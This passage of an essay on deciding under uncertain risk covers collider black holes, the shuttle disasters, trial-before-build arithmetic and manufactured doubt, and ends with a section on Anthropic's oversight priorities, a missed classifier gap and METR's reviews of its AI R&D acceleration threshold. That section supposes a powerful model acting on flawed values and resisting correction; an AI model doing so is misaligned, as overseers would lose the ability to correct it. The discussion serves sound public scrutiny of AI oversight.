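These last two numbers are guesses, and the expected toll depends heavily on them. According to the paper, we have very little idea of the chance of disaster given a flaw. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw and a 1-in-1,000 risk if there is one, the expected toll is 650 deaths. But a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true together, for example that the collider makes black holes, and that they do not evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly. If each of these four has a 1% chance and they are independent, the risk given a flaw is one in 100 million, and the expected toll is 0.0065 deaths. They may not be independent, though, because one mistake about gravity could make several of them true.

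*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers similar complaints by arguing that risk managers always have to work with rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement. Doing nothing is itself a choice, so they cannot avoid the problem by refusing to estimate. Sometimes they can also estimate from past failures. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman inferred that there would probably be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds a flight, that is a 1-in-500 risk per engine per flight from faults nobody had yet found.

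No such record exists for the end of the world, so the formula could not settle whether CERN should have started the collider. It does show that 10⁻⁴⁰ was the wrong figure to compare with the stakes, and that another independent argument would have helped more than a more precise version of the existing ones. CERN has collided protons since 2009 without harm, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

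### Trying before building

When the probabilities are this uncertain, people can often do better by changing the decision than by refining the estimate. Suppose a project will gain 10 if it is safe and lose 100 if it is not, and that its engineers are 95% confident that it is safe. Building now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

on average. This is better than abandoning the project, which is worth 0. Building is worthwhile whenever their confidence is above 100/110, or about 91%, which is the acceptance threshold for these stakes. But suppose that a trial costing 1 would reveal the answer first. They would then build only if the project was safe, and the expected value would be

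0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

The trial is worth paying for as long as it costs less than 5, the expected loss that it prevents.

A trial is also much less sensitive to mistakes in the analysis. If the engineers were overconfident and the true figure is 85%, the values become:

| Choice | If 95% likely to be safe | If 85% likely to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Run the trial, then decide | 8.5 | 7.5 |
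| Abandon the project | 0 | 0 |

If the analysis is overconfident by ten points, building now goes from a good bet to a terrible one, but the value of the trial barely changes. The minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities, also favors the trial. The trial's regret is at most 1, compared with 10 for abandoning a safe project and 100 for building an unsafe one.

Making a decision reversible can achieve the same thing without a trial, because the engineers learn from the project itself. If they could shut it down as soon as it went wrong, and so lose only 20, building now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, which is again 8.5.

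All this depends on the warning coming before the harm. If more than four out of five unsafe projects cause the full loss of 100 during the trial, the trial is worth less than building now. Castle Bravo was itself a trial. Kunkle and Ristvet describe the device as an experiment designed to collect data, and the scientists learned its true yield from the same explosion that contaminated the islands. If lithium-7 caused the error, a laboratory measurement of how it reacts with fast neutrons could have revealed the problem much more cheaply.

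A trial may also fail to reveal the fault. Suppose it catches only some of the dangerous faults and never raises a false alarm. It is then worth 3.5 plus 5 times the share it catches, so it must catch more than one in five to beat the 4.5 from building now. The shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost were a trial that missed an important fault. Challenger launched on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle, and cold rubber seals a joint less well. More launches in mild weather would not have revealed the effect of cold on the seal.

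Feynman recommended testing in a way that finds faults early. Engineers usually test an engine's materials first, then parts such as bearings, and only then the whole machine, so they find most faults while they are cheap to fix. NASA instead designed and assembled the shuttle's main engine all at once. When turbine blades cracked, engineers could not easily tell whether the metal, the heat or the vibration was the cause, and they did not want to destroy a complete engine to find out. Feynman thought much better of the shuttle's software. Its developers tested each new piece of code before combining it with others, and a separate group then looked for errors as a suspicious customer would. That group found unexpected errors only about six times.

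### Manufactured doubt and the price of caution

People who profit from delay can exploit fallibilism. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product", when the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already very strong. Instead of showing that smoking was safe, the industry only had to persuade people that scientists were not yet certain, which is true of everything in science.

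The possibility of error is a reason to wait only if it is large enough to affect the decision. Suppose a regulator is 99% confident that a product is deadly and would restrict it at any confidence above 50%. The manufacturer asks her to wait for one more study, which would find no effect 5% of the time if the product is deadly and 95% of the time if it is harmless. Even if the study found no effect, her confidence would fall only to 84%, and she would still restrict the product. She therefore has no reason to wait, though she can remain open to changing her mind. If a second, independent study also found no effect, her confidence would fall to 22%, and she should then lift the restriction.

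Demanding certainty places the burden of proof on one side. The night before Challenger flew, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. NASA's managers had much weaker grounds for thinking it safe. A fallibilist should ask how likely each side is to be wrong, and what would happen if it were.

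The opposite worry is that attention to remote risks will stop people from doing anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a version of this that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster justifies caution at any probability, then anyone can block a project by describing a terrible enough outcome. The paper argues that this is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people cite there are not tiny, but that argument does not address risks whose probabilities are tiny.

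Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning holds only when nobody has described a way for the disaster to happen. Black holes at a collider were a specific possibility, so CERN had a duty to investigate them, and physicists did so at a modest cost compared with that of the collider.

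Caution also does harm, for example when patients go untreated while a regulator waits for another drug trial. In the project example, suppose the trial takes so long that half of the gain is lost. The value of running it falls from 8.5 to 3.75, and the engineers should build now if they trust their 95%. If they think the true figure may be only 85%, they should still wait, because the trial is worth 3.25 and building now would lose 6.5. An estimate of the harm from delay may be as wrong as an estimate of the risk, and people who favour a project have reasons to exaggerate that harm.

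### Overseers and thresholds in AI

AI developers face both problems, because their models may have faults that no test has shown and waiting for clear evidence may take too long. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, tells them to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over their own ethical judgement. The stated reason is that current training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. A model that defers to people who turn out to be wrong does some harm, but they can usually correct their mistake later, whereas they may not get the chance if a powerful model acts on bad values and resists correction.

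This argument requires overseers who notice when something is wrong, and they can fail too. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its classifiers, which are automated filters, for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog rud.is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's criticism applies to the argument for low risk and does not show that the risk was high.

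Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of improvement in AI. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but people who read only that could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. The company could have avoided this by following Jeffrey's advice to report the estimate and leave the threshold to the user.

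In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times with other companies' models included.

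On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. This is a sensible way to use a warning threshold. If research is accelerating, a company that waits for an unambiguous measurement may get it only after building the models the threshold was meant to prepare it for. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction, and outsiders have little way to check this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
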